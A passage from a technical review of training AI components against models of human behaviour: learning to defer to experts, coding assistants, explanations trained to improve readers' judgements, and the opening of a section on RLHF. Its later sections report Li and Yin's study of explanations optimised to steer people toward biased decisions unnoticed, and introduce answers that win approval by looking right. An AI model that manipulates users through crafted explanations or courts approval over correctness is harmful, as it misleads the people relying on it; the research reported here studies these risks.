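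The blend concentrates the predictor's training on cases that the expert won't see or gets wrong. Suppose the predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the expert also chose it, and the loss is the usual logarithmic one. With q = 0.2, the loss falls at a rate of 1.18 as that probability rises. With q = 0.8, the rate is only 0.22, so training does little to improve the predictor on a case that the expert will handle. If the expert's answer was wrong, the rate is 1.67 whatever q is.

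When the system is in use, it must either ask the expert or use the predictor's answer. It asks the expert when q is greater than (1 − q) times the predictor's highest probability. With q = 0.4, it asks when the predictor is 60% sure (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is less than 0.4) but not when the predictor is 90% sure (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54).

Wilder and colleagues also built a version that estimates the value of asking the expert. It uses three models. The first predicts the right answer from the case, the second predicts the expert's answer from the case, and the third predicts the right answer from the case and the expert's answer together. The second model is a human surrogate. Suppose a slide has a 70% chance of being healthy and the expert is right 90% of the time. Asking raises the expected accuracy from 70% to 90%, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than 0.2. If the slide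 has a 95% chance of being healthy, asking is worth nothing, because the slide would still have a 68% chance of being healthy after the expert reported cancer, and the decision would be the same. Joint training replaces each hard choice in this calculation with a smooth one and backpropagates through all three models.

### Why recorded answers are enough

Training these classifiers doesn't require a gradient through the expert. The expert sees the original case and none of the machine's output, so changing the machine's parameters can affect whether the system uses the expert's answer, but not the answer itself. Developers can therefore collect the expert's answers once and treat them as another column in the data.

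The recordings also cover every training case, including those the query policy would not send to the expert, so both outcomes are known for each case. Cursor, by contrast, has no data on how a programmer would have reacted to a suggestion it didn't show. This advantage ends when the system goes into use. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a setting where the right answer becomes available only for cases sent to the expert, and only after they have waited in a queue.

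### What joint training gained

Wilder and colleagues tested their methods on two tasks. The first was sorting galaxies into five classes. A single volunteer's label served as the expert's answer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the correct label. The second was finding breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 127 slides. A panel of pathologists judged the slides under realistic time pressure, and another pathologist with unlimited time provided the correct labels.

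The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss (errors plus the cost of questions) in the version that estimates the value of asking. The ranges cover question costs from 0 to 0.2.

| Task | Size of the neural networks | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Cancer | One layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
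| Cancer | Two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |

Small models gained most from joint training, because they can't do well on everything and have to give up some cases. Joint training also helped more when Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. With the blended loss and 50 hidden units, the two versions had tied on the cancer task, but with the unequal weighting the joint one was up to 10% better. The improvements on galaxies were statistically significant, but several of those on cancer weren't, as one would expect with 127 slides.

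On the cancer task, 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. The separately trained model had an error rate of 29% in that group. The jointly trained model made no errors there, but it made more errors than the separately trained model on slides that the pathologists judged almost perfectly. This matches the pattern of model 2, though the group contains only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement amounts to roughly four slides.

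### When a model trained to work alone falls short

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, worked out when separate training is bound to be suboptimal. For any given model, they proved, the best policy is to send a case to the expert when

model's expected loss − expert's expected loss > t

The threshold t is zero if the expert has unlimited time. Otherwise it is just high enough to keep the expert's share of cases within the limit.

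When a model trained to handle every case reaches its optimum, the gradient of its loss averages to zero over all cases. Okati and colleagues look at the average gradient over only the cases the best policy sends to the expert. If that average isn't zero, the average over the remaining cases isn't zero either, since the two have to cancel. The model could then do better on the cases it keeps, so training it to work alone was the wrong choice.

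For example, half of a garage's repairs take 2 hours and half take 12, and a very simple model can give only one estimate for all of them. Its best estimate is 7 hours, with a squared error of 25 on every repair. A mechanic's estimates have an average squared error of 4 for long repairs and 30 for short ones, so the mechanic should estimate the long repairs and the model the short ones. The team's average squared error is then (4 + 25)/2 = 14.5. But the model's estimate is now too high, because it was chosen to fit the long repairs as well. Changing it to 2 hours reduces the team's error to (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

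A model flexible enough to estimate both kinds correctly would have no such conflict. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) bound the accuracy lost through separate training when there are two possible answers. They measure the flexibility of a class of models by its VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Whatever classes the developers choose, there is some task and some expert for which separate training lowers accuracy by at least 1/(d + 1). That is 10 percentage points for d = 9 and 0.1 percentage points for d = 999. With well-chosen classes, the reduction is never more than the query policy's VC dimension divided by d.

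Separate training can also use more data. Joint training needs the expert's answer for every case, while a predictor trained alone can learn from any case with a known outcome. Charusaie and colleagues show that this can make separate training the better choice if expert answers are scarce and the class of models contains the best possible classifier.

Okati and colleagues' own training method alternates between the two components. It finds the cases on which the model does best relative to the expert, trains the model on those, and repeats. At the end it trains a second network to predict which cases should go to the expert, because nobody knows the losses on a new case in advance. On a small artificial problem, the average losses were as follows:

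| Model | Who handles the cases | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to work alone | Model only | 0.0053 |
| Trained to work alone | Model and expert, best policy for this model | 0.0020 |
| Trained for the team | Model and expert, best policy for this model | 0.0009 |
| Trained for the team | Model and expert, policy made for the other model | 0.0031 |

Good routing alone achieved three quarters of the total improvement. With joint training, developers risk being unable to judge or replace one component without the other, as the last row shows. If someone installed the better model and kept the old policy, the loss would rise from 0.0020 to 0.0031, and the new model would appear to be at fault.

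Okati and colleagues tested their method on recorded labels for tweets and galaxies, and report that it made fewer errors than four alternatives at every limit on the expert's time. They didn't test it with people who knew a machine was choosing their cases.

### When experts know that a machine is involved

Experts' recorded answers are valid only if the experts would give the same answers when working with the classifier. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. A model had passed on all of these photographs because they were too difficult for it. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told that the model had deferred to them, perhaps because they expected a hard picture and concentrated more.

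Also showing people the model's prediction made them less accurate. On pictures the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 50% in the other conditions.

Joint training makes this problem worse because it lets the model become bad at the cases that the expert receives. Suppose that seeing a wrong prediction lowers the expert's accuracy by 25 percentage points, and seeing a right one has no effect. On kind A, model 1 is wrong 10% of the time and model 2 is wrong 40% of the time. The expert's accuracy drops from 95% to 92.5% with model 1 and to 85% with model 2. The teams now score 81.25% and 85%, so half of model 2's advantage is gone. A system with a model like model 2 should hide its predictions on the cases it sends to the expert.

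Hiding a prediction isn't neutral either. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real hospital cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and an AI model gave a score for each. One group saw all the scores. For the other group, the researchers used the true diagnoses to find the model's wrong predictions and replaced them with a message that the model "defers to you". They also hid a few correct predictions, since no real system would choose perfectly. These are the results for the conditions with predictions marked for hiding:

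| What clinicians saw | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The predictions, nearly all wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

A developer relying on recorded answers would have predicted the results in the top row for the clinicians who saw the message. The difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken the model's silence about heart failure as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before and by 13 among the others, so experience may help. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could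 also explain some of the change.

Evidence from everyday practice is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 119 radiologists in Germany who screened 461,818 women. The radiologists could use optional software that tagged some scans as normal and warned them if they judged a highly suspicious scan to be normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on one without a tag or warning. Tagged scans are easier, so the tag may explain only part of the difference. Screening with the software found 17.6% more cancers than screening without it, after adjustment for differences between the two groups.

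Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody read the tagged scans, detection would still be 16.7% higher than without the software. This calculation reuses recorded decisions in the same way as Wilder and colleagues' training. Eisemann and colleagues removed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in tagged scans, but assumed that radiologists would read the other scans as before. But cancer would then be present in about 1.6% of the scans radiologists read instead of 0.6%, so they might become quicker to suspect it.

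Experts' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.70% in the late morning. Most methods ignore such changes, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) explicitly excludes them from its analysis. A specialised model depends more on the expert. If the expert's accuracy on kind A fell below 75%, the team with model 2 would score less than 80%, and model 1 alone would be better.

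Mou and colleagues give the query policy a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right. This improved accuracy with simulated experts, some of which followed the accuracy curves of real people labelling images. But the policy gets new information only from the cases it sends, so if it stops sending them to a tired expert, it has no direct way to detect that the expert has recovered.

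### Training advice for a person who may ignore it

In many jobs the model only advises and the person makes every final decision. Recorded answers are then no longer enough, because the person responds to the model's output. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, instead assume how the person responds. Their user sees the model's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or does the work personally, whichever has the higher expected payoff. The researchers wrote this human surrogate by hand instead of learning it from data.

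In the main setting, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A user who does the task is always right but loses 0.5 for the effort, which leaves 0.5. Accepting a model's answer that is right with probability p scores 2p − 1 on average, so the user accepts when the model is at least 75% confident.

A model that has a 74% chance of being right on every case, and reports that confidence, is then useless, because the user still decides every case and the team earns 0.5. Another model is right on 90% of one half of the cases and 50% of the other half. Its overall accuracy is only 70%, but the user can accept its answers on the easier half and decide the rest, so the team earns (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65.

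Bansal and colleagues found it difficult to train directly for the team's payoff. When the user ignores the model, small changes to its output don't affect the payoff, so the gradient is zero. Untrained models were unsure about nearly everything and never improved, so they had to start from a model already trained for accuracy.

The results don't show that the method helps. The training objective uses the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so it rewards greater confidence in an answer that the user would have accepted anyway, while the payoff counts only whether the accepted answer was right. On data about hospital deaths, one model's score on the training objective rose from 0.694 to 0.760, but its payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The payoff fell on all four real datasets, with both types of model tested, and rose only on artificial data.

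No people took part in these experiments either. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did worse with wrong advice than with none, so they weren't overriding it as reliably as the assumed user would. Bansal and colleagues call for tests with people as the next step.

### An objective based on leaving decisions to the user

Another way to avoid modelling the person's response is to give the assistant an objective that doesn't depend on it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) does this for a coding assistant. Its method needs only existing program text, whereas Cursor trains its model on whether programmers accept suggestions. The assistant is meant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

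Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. Ellis and colleagues define it for a programmer as the mutual information between the next token the programmer writes and the text that follows, or how much knowing one helps predict the other. This mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable the token is. When the next token is easy to guess, writing it gives the programmer hardly any influence, so the assistant may as well write it.

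To create a training example, the method cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how probable the real continuation is. It then selects the longest continuation of i tokens for which

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

and trains the assistant to write exactly that and stop. With η = 4, the continuation needs a probability above 1/16. If the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the first four together have a probability of 0.32 and all five have 0.03, so the training example ends after four.

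Predictable text can't have much influence, so it offers little empowerment, but unpredictable text may have little influence too. The assistant would learn to stop at the wording of a comment, for example, which is hard to guess but rarely affects the rest of the program. It would also learn to complete common mistakes, because the method rewards likely text even when it is wrong.

Eighteen people tried the assistant on programming problems, spending 15 minutes with it and 15 with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which.

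| | Empowerment-trained | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% corresponds to 14 of the 18 people, and a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. Participants accepted fewer suggestions from the trained assistant, about 17 each compared with 21. They evidently valued having fewer interruptions and less to correct. A filter on the untrained model might have provided some of the same benefit, but the study didn't include one.

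Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 in simulations but chose η = 4 for the study because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it. The value of 4 is stricter. It requires a probability above 80%, and would have ended the training example above after a single token. Tuning one number with a few volunteers is much easier than tuning a whole model, but the right value may differ for professional software, since all the experiments used competition-style problems.

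In the simulations, the assistant more than doubled the share of problems that a simulated programmer solved, compared with the best alternative for the same underlying model. The simulated programmer was the language model Gemma 3, which had also written all the programs in the training data, so the assistant had learned to predict the same model it was helping. The assistant also did better than the alternatives when a different model, Llama 3.3, was the programmer, which means that familiarity with Gemma 3 can't explain the whole benefit.

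## Written explanations trained to improve readers' decisions

An assistant can advise people without giving an answer, by pointing out what to look at and leaving the judgement to them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write hints that help people tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. They tried several training targets on this one task, including readers' preferences and two kinds of human surrogate, and tested all of them with real readers.

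Half of the texts are Reddit posts written before the release of ChatGPT. For the other half, the researchers had GPT-5.4 summarise each post and write a new one of similar length from the summary. The upstream component, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.6, reads a text and writes two to six hints, each beginning "Look for", without giving a verdict. The reader sees the text and the hints and chooses "human-written" or "AI-written". There is no downstream component, because the score is whether the reader was right.

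### A surrogate fitted to 21,263 decisions

The quantity to maximise is the expected correctness of the reader's decision:

J(θ) = E[ Σ P(a | x, e) · U(a, y) ], summed over both possible decisions a

Here x is the text, e is the explanation and y is the true author. U is 1 if the decision matches y and 0 otherwise, so J is the share of readers who answer correctly. P, the probability that a reader makes each decision, is unknown, so the surrogate has to estimate it.

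To collect data for the surrogate, Shu and colleagues had three leading language models write explanations for 2,712 texts and kept two dissimilar ones for each text. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers on a public website made 21,263 decisions. They were right 51.3% of the time overall, 61.2% on human-written texts and 41.2% on AI-written ones. The two explanations per text provide some of the deliberate variation that the study of faces and loans lacked. When readers respond differently to the same text, the surrogate can attribute the difference to the explanation.

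The surrogate is small. A frozen copy of Qwen processes the text and the explanation, and five small networks each use the 5,120 numbers in Qwen's last layer to predict the chance that a reader will answer "AI". The final prediction is the average of these five predictions.

The surrogate's log loss was 0.57 on texts it was not trained on. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would give 0.69. A version given only the text scored 0.67, so most of what the surrogate could predict came from the explanation. It did less well at ranking two explanations of the same text by how many readers they led to the right answer, scoring 64.1%, where guessing would score 50%.

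That score is better than it looks, because each explanation had only about four readers. Suppose one explanation leads 60% of people to the right answer and another leads 40%. With four readers each, the observed results often tie or come out in the wrong order, so even a surrogate that always picked the better explanation would score only 71% on such pairs. When the observed accuracies differed by at least 25 percentage points, the actual surrogate ranked 72.4% of pairs correctly.

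### Training the explanations

For each text, Qwen writes eight explanations, and GRPO, the same version of the score-function estimator that trained the chat assistants, compares their rewards. The objective is

log q − 0.04 · (drift from the starting model) − 0.001 · (length in tokens)

where q is the surrogate's probability that a reader will answer correctly. The drift is the KL divergence, which measures how much more probable the trained model makes its own explanations than the starting model does. Penalising it helps to keep the explanations close to the kind the surrogate has data on. Training doesn't backpropagate through the surrogate, but explanations that the surrogate overrates can still do harm.

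The logarithm gives extra weight to explanations that would mislead most readers. Raising q from 10% to 20% adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12. This weighting can conflict with the stated objective. If half of a model's explanations lead to 90% accuracy and half to 30%, the average is 60%. A model whose explanations always lead to 58% accuracy helps fewer readers but gets a higher reward, −0.54 compared with −0.65. Shu and colleagues acknowledge the difference and leave a comparison with a plain accuracy reward to future work.

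The reward depends on the correct answer, but Qwen's only input is the text, both during training and afterwards. Qwen can therefore guide readers to the correct answer only to the extent that it can identify the author from the text.

### Seven conditions and one task

The other trained conditions start from the same model and use the same estimator, but with different rewards:

- **The model's own accuracy.** Qwen writes its hints and then a verdict. The reward is +1 if the verdict is right and −1 if it's wrong.
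- **Readers' preferences.** In 18,891 comparisons, 1,819 people chose the better of two explanations. A reward model learned to predict their choices.
- **Synthetic decisions.** The method is the same as in the main condition, except that Qwen itself made all 21,263 decisions used to fit the surrogate.

Three more conditions involved no training. In one, readers saw only the text. In another, the original Qwen wrote the hints. In the last, Qwen also received examples of explanations that had helped or misled earlier readers.

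Shu and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,277 people to the seven conditions and collected 14,789 decisions on 678 new texts. The accuracies below are estimates adjusted for differences between participants and between texts.

| What the explanations were trained on | Readers | Human-written texts | AI-written texts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, text only | 81 | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
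| No training | 60 | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
| No training, examples in the instructions | 38 | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| Readers' preferences | 97 | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| The model's own accuracy | 326 | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| Surrogate fitted to synthetic decisions | 350 | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
| Surrogate fitted to real decisions | 325 | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the last row is 62.2% to 65.3%, and for the synthetic surrogate it is 53.5% to 56.8%. Every kind of explanation helped somewhat with human-written texts, but only the surrogate fitted to real decisions raised readers' accuracy above 50% on AI-written texts.

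The website didn't run all seven conditions at the same time, so some of the differences could come from having different visitors. Some groups were also small. These problems matter most for the order of the middle rows, which differ by only a point or two. They are much less likely to explain the gap of more than 8 points between the two surrogates, which had over 300 readers each.

### Explanations that people like and explanations that work

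The model rewarded for its own accuracy gave the right verdict 85.6% of the time, but people who read its hints did hardly better than chance. This is a credit assignment error, since the hints and the verdict share one reward. A misleading hint gets the full reward if the verdict after it is right. If all eight attempts at a text end in the right verdict, they all get the same reward, so training can't favor the better hints.

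Training on preferences also achieved its own aim, since people in a separate test chose the resulting explanations over those of the original three models 62.2% of the time. But the preferences used for training had little to do with accuracy. Shu and colleagues looked at AI-written texts for which one explanation pointed towards an AI author and the other towards a human one. People preferred the one that correctly pointed towards AI 50.8% of the time, so the reward model could learn almost nothing from these choices about who wrote a text. When one explanation was more than 50 words longer than the other, people chose it 58.7% of the time, so the reward model could learn to favour length.

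*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar split between opinions and behaviour in hospital shift planning. Participants valued explanations of the AI's advice, but the explanations didn't significantly change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that participants spent more time on the explanations and less on the shift plan, so an explanation that people like may draw their attention away from the evidence they are supposed to be judging.

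### The reader who already knew the answer

The synthetic surrogate failed because Qwen, which played the reader, had too much knowledge to stand in for people. It was right 76.4% of the time, while people given the same explanations were right 51.3% of the time. The simulated chat users, by contrast, failed because they were too cooperative.

A reader that can already recognise AI writing doesn't need the explanation, so its decisions give little evidence about which explanations help. Suppose a good explanation raises people's accuracy from 40% to 60% but raises the language model's only from 90% to 92%. The logarithmic reward rises by 0.41 with the real surrogate and by 0.02 with the synthetic one. At a penalty of 0.001 per token, 22 extra tokens would cancel the smaller gain. The synthetic surrogate also predicted its own reader more accurately, with a log loss of 0.15 compared with 0.57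 for the real one, so a developer who looked only at prediction error would have chosen the wrong surrogate.

Shu and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for it from another task. Language models had to predict a classifier's outputs with the help of explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so always choosing the correct class would score 50%. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% when they received only the task and the names of the classes, and explanations added little. In a test where the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, two explanation methods both scored 71.2%, although one described "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" and the other used "scholarship" and "professor".

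This may also explain why the synthetic surrogate (55.2%) did about as well as rewarding the model's own accuracy (54.7%). When Qwen is both the writer and the reader, the two rewards measure nearly the same thing.

Better instructions might help, since Shu and colleagues' prompt only asked Qwen to decide whether an AI or a human had written the text, and didn't mention ordinary readers or their mistakes. But it is hard to stop language models from using their knowledge. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. When the researchers asked two of the models directly, in 96 questions each, neither ever claimed to know a real item. Yet across all five models, the simulated respondents rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale,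 than invented items with similar names. The names themselves could explain some of that difference, but a simulated reader could still use special knowledge while denying that it has any.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports a related mismatch, in which models decide consistently and rationally instead of replicating human decision-making. Synthetic feedback can still be useful. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) describes explanations of an agent's behaviour trained on rewards derived from a language model, with an extra model to allow for noise in those rewards. Human evaluators predicted the agent's decisions more accurately with the trained explanations. This may be because an agent's next decision is hard to guess without an explanation, so a simulated reader has to use the explanation.

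### How well the real surrogate held up

Fitting the surrogate to people doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate, because training changes the explanations. Shu and colleagues checked its predictions against the decisions in the final experiment:

| What the explanations were trained on | Accuracy predicted by the surrogate | Readers' actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fitted to real decisions | 71.2% | 63.7% |
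| Surrogate fitted to synthetic decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| The model's own accuracy | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Readers' preferences | 51.4% | 54.3% |

The paper concludes that the surrogate closely tracks people's responses, with an average error of 4.5 percentage points when each condition is split into human-written and AI-written texts. But the surrogate overrated the explanations that had been optimised against it, and only those, by 7.5 points overall. This is the most important error, and the average obscures it. The surrogate predicted an advantage of 16.1 points over the synthetic condition, but the real advantage was 8.6, so readers showed only about half of the predicted improvement.

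The pattern fits what usually happens in training, which is that the model moves towards messages that the surrogate overrates. Unusually careless visitors can't explain it, because the same surrogate didn't overpredict anyone else's accuracy. The penalty for drifting from the starting model evidently reduced the problem but didn't prevent it. Unlike Hilgard and colleagues, Shu and colleagues didn't refit their surrogate to new decisions, so a second round might recover part of the missing improvement.

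The surrogate also models an average reader. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* that people who rarely or never use language models detect AI writing poorly and are overconfident about it, while frequent users do well. Shu and colleagues collected no information about their volunteers' experience with language models. A frequent user might gain much less from the hints, or lose accuracy by trusting a wrong one.

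### Hints or a verdict in disguise?

The explanations don't state a verdict, but their wording can imply one. Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether each explanation pointed towards a human or an AI author. When the text was AI-written, 81.4% of the explanations trained on real decisions pointed towards an AI, compared with less than 40% in every other condition.

One example is an AI-written post in which a supposed student needs help with a computing project but insists on doing the work personally. The model trained on real decisions produces a hint to look for "carefully balanced disclaimers". The model trained on preferences produces a hint that presents the same sentence as a sign of "self-aware ethical boundaries common in genuine student queries". Because both hints use the same evidence, only their descriptions of it suggest how the reader should decide.

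The direction of the hints may account for nearly all of the improvement on AI-written texts. With the original explanations, readers of those texts were right 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed towards an AI and 37.3% when they pointed towards a person. If 81.4% of the hints point towards an AI, and people respond to each kind as before, their accuracy should be

0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% = 60.1%

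The actual figure was 60.7%. With 40% of hints pointing towards an AI, the same calculation gives 48.5%, close to the best of the other conditions. The calculation is rough, because the judge relied on word lists compiled from the explanations, and hints that point towards an AI may also be better in other ways. Still, it suggests that better evidence or clearer writing explains little of the difference.

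Explanations trained on real decisions made readers better at telling the two kinds of text apart, rather than just more suspicious of everything. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates two quantities that overall accuracy can mix up: sensitivity, which is how well people tell two kinds of case apart, and the decision criterion, which is how far they lean towards one answer. By the standard formulas, readers who saw only the text had a sensitivity of 0.01 and a criterion of 0.12, where a positive criterion means leaning towards "human". With the explanations, sensitivity rose to 0.71, while the criterion barely changed, at 0.08. Readers could also have improved by just following hints that are usually right.

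No condition showed people the model's verdict, which is the obvious comparison. The model trained for its own accuracy was right 85.6% of the time. Readers who adopted its verdict in only 38% of cases, and otherwise did as well as people with the text alone, would reach 63.8% accuracy. Hilgard and colleagues included this kind of condition in their loan study, and a plain prediction worked about as well as the trained face.

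Shu and colleagues deliberately left out the verdict because people tend to anchor on an AI's stated opinion. However, their results suggest that hints can anchor people too. Readers correctly identified AI-written texts 45.4% of the time with no explanation but only 37.3% of the time with hints that pointed to a human author, although these figures come from different stages of the study. A reader may take a hint such as "carefully balanced" for a neutral description, whereas a verdict at least shows that the model favours one answer.

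*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a way to measure this. It tests whether a model can predict the answer from the explanation alone, and uses the result to sort the explanations into those that give the answer away and those that don't. It then measures how much the explanations help within each group and averages the two results, so a method can't score well just by giving away more answers. The paper also reasonably points out that giving away the answer doesn't make an explanation bad, since a doctor's explanation of a diagnosis, for example, would normally reveal the diagnosis.

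Poché and colleagues recommend adding a condition whose explanations only reveal the answer. When they hid the class names to stop their language models from relying on prior knowledge, explanations that just named the class beat every real method. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* has a suitable design for experiments with people. Its 290 participants judged whether a text contained a theme, with no AI help, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with other interpretations to explore, or evidence without a recommendation. Running Shu and colleagues' task this way would show what the hints add to a verdict. Testing readers again without the hints would show whether they had learned to recognise AI writing.

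Shu and colleagues repeated the method on a second task, deciding whether a Democrat or a Republican had given a short speech in the US Congress. They fitted a new surrogate to 11,615 decisions by 2,413 people and tested the trained explanations on 300 new speeches. Readers were right 61.7% of the time with the trained explanations, compared with 51.2% for untrained explanations with examples in the instructions and 50.7% for the speech alone. The first result therefore probably didn't depend on a peculiarity of Reddit posts. But the test had only these three conditions, so it doesn't show whether real decisions were necessary or whether naming the party would have worked better.

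### Steering people towards a chosen answer

A surrogate of the reader can be used to pursue any target, including a harmful one. Li and Yin (2024) tried both harmful and non-harmful targets in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants saw the AI's recommendation and a score for each feature showing how much it supposedly contributed. The four tasks were judging whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is biased and whether a text is toxic.

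Li and Yin first showed 272 people explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, and randomly altered ones. They then trained a small neural network to predict each person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation's scores. It predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

Next they chose a decision they wanted people to make. They started from random scores and adjusted them in up to 100 small steps, backpropagating through the surrogate to make this decision more likely. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. The search adjusted the scores for each case separately, so there was no explanation-writing network to train.

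The scores' total was also supposed to support the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation wouldn't openly contradict it. For example, suppose the AI predicts a high income, and the unmanipulated scores are +0.4 for education, +0.2 for working hours and −0.1 for age, a total of +0.5. Scores of −0.3, +0.2 and +0.15 would also satisfy the rule, because they total +0.05, but they make the prediction look doubtful. The published penalty for breaking this rule is 0 if the total's sign matches the recommendation and 1 if it doesn't, so it has no slope to guide the search. According to Li and Yin's appendix, the manipulated scores agreed with the recommendation about as well as LIME's did, but less well than SHAP's.

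In the harmful version, the target depended on group membership rather than the right answer. The explanations pushed people to judge that men had high incomes and women had low ones, and that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't. In the two text tasks, the target depended on the text's political leaning or on the race of the people attacked in it.

People's decisions became less fair. The gap between groups in false positives, such as wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend, grew significantly in the income and reoffending tasks. The gap in false negatives grew significantly in the bias task. Only three of the eight comparisons were significant, though that is far more than chance would normally produce. Everyone working on the same case saw the same AI prediction, so the explanations must have caused the difference.

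For the helpful version, Li and Yin used a statistical method that combines people's independent judgements with the AI's prediction and is usually more accurate than either. The explanations steered people towards this combined answer. In three of the four tasks, people were significantly more accurate with these explanations than with LIME or SHAP. The exception was toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. As in Shu and colleagues' experiment, participants didn't see the combined answer directly, so the study doesn't show that adjusting the explanation was the best way to use it.

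Participants rated the explanations on six scales, including usefulness, transparency and trust. Their ratings of the helpful explanations didn't differ significantly from their ratings of the ordinary ones, and they rated the harmful explanations nearly as highly. The clearest exception was the toxicity task, where participants trusted the AI significantly less with the harmful explanations than with LIME's.

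Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. Their evidence is indirect, since each participant saw only one kind of explanation and the survey didn't ask whether anything seemed wrong. But the ratings show that a developer who monitored only user satisfaction would probably have missed the harm in three of the four tasks.

Li and Yin also warn that data on how people respond to AI advice needs protection, because anyone who has it can build such a surrogate. Shu and colleagues have released their decision data and trained model for other researchers to use. Someone could use the same data to train misleading explanations by replacing the right answer in the reward with one they chose.

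## Language models trained on a human judge's approval

Li and Yin's explanations misled people because the researchers had chosen a harmful target. A language model trained to win a person's approval can also learn to mislead, even when its developers only want good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chat assistants, rewards this approval. The language model is the upstream component, its answer is the message, and a person judges the answer. There is no downstream component, because the person's judgement is the score.

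Training needs far more judgements than people can give, so they take part only at the start:

1. The language model writes answers, and people rate them or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these judgements.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a score-function estimator makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model is a human surrogate. If people compared answers in pairs, it usually gives each answer a score r such that

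P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another should then win 73% of comparisons. As with the written explanations, the danger is that the surrogate overrates some answers, not that its slopes are wrong.

### Two ways to earn approval

An answer can win approval by being right or by looking right:

approval = c · a + (1 − c) · w

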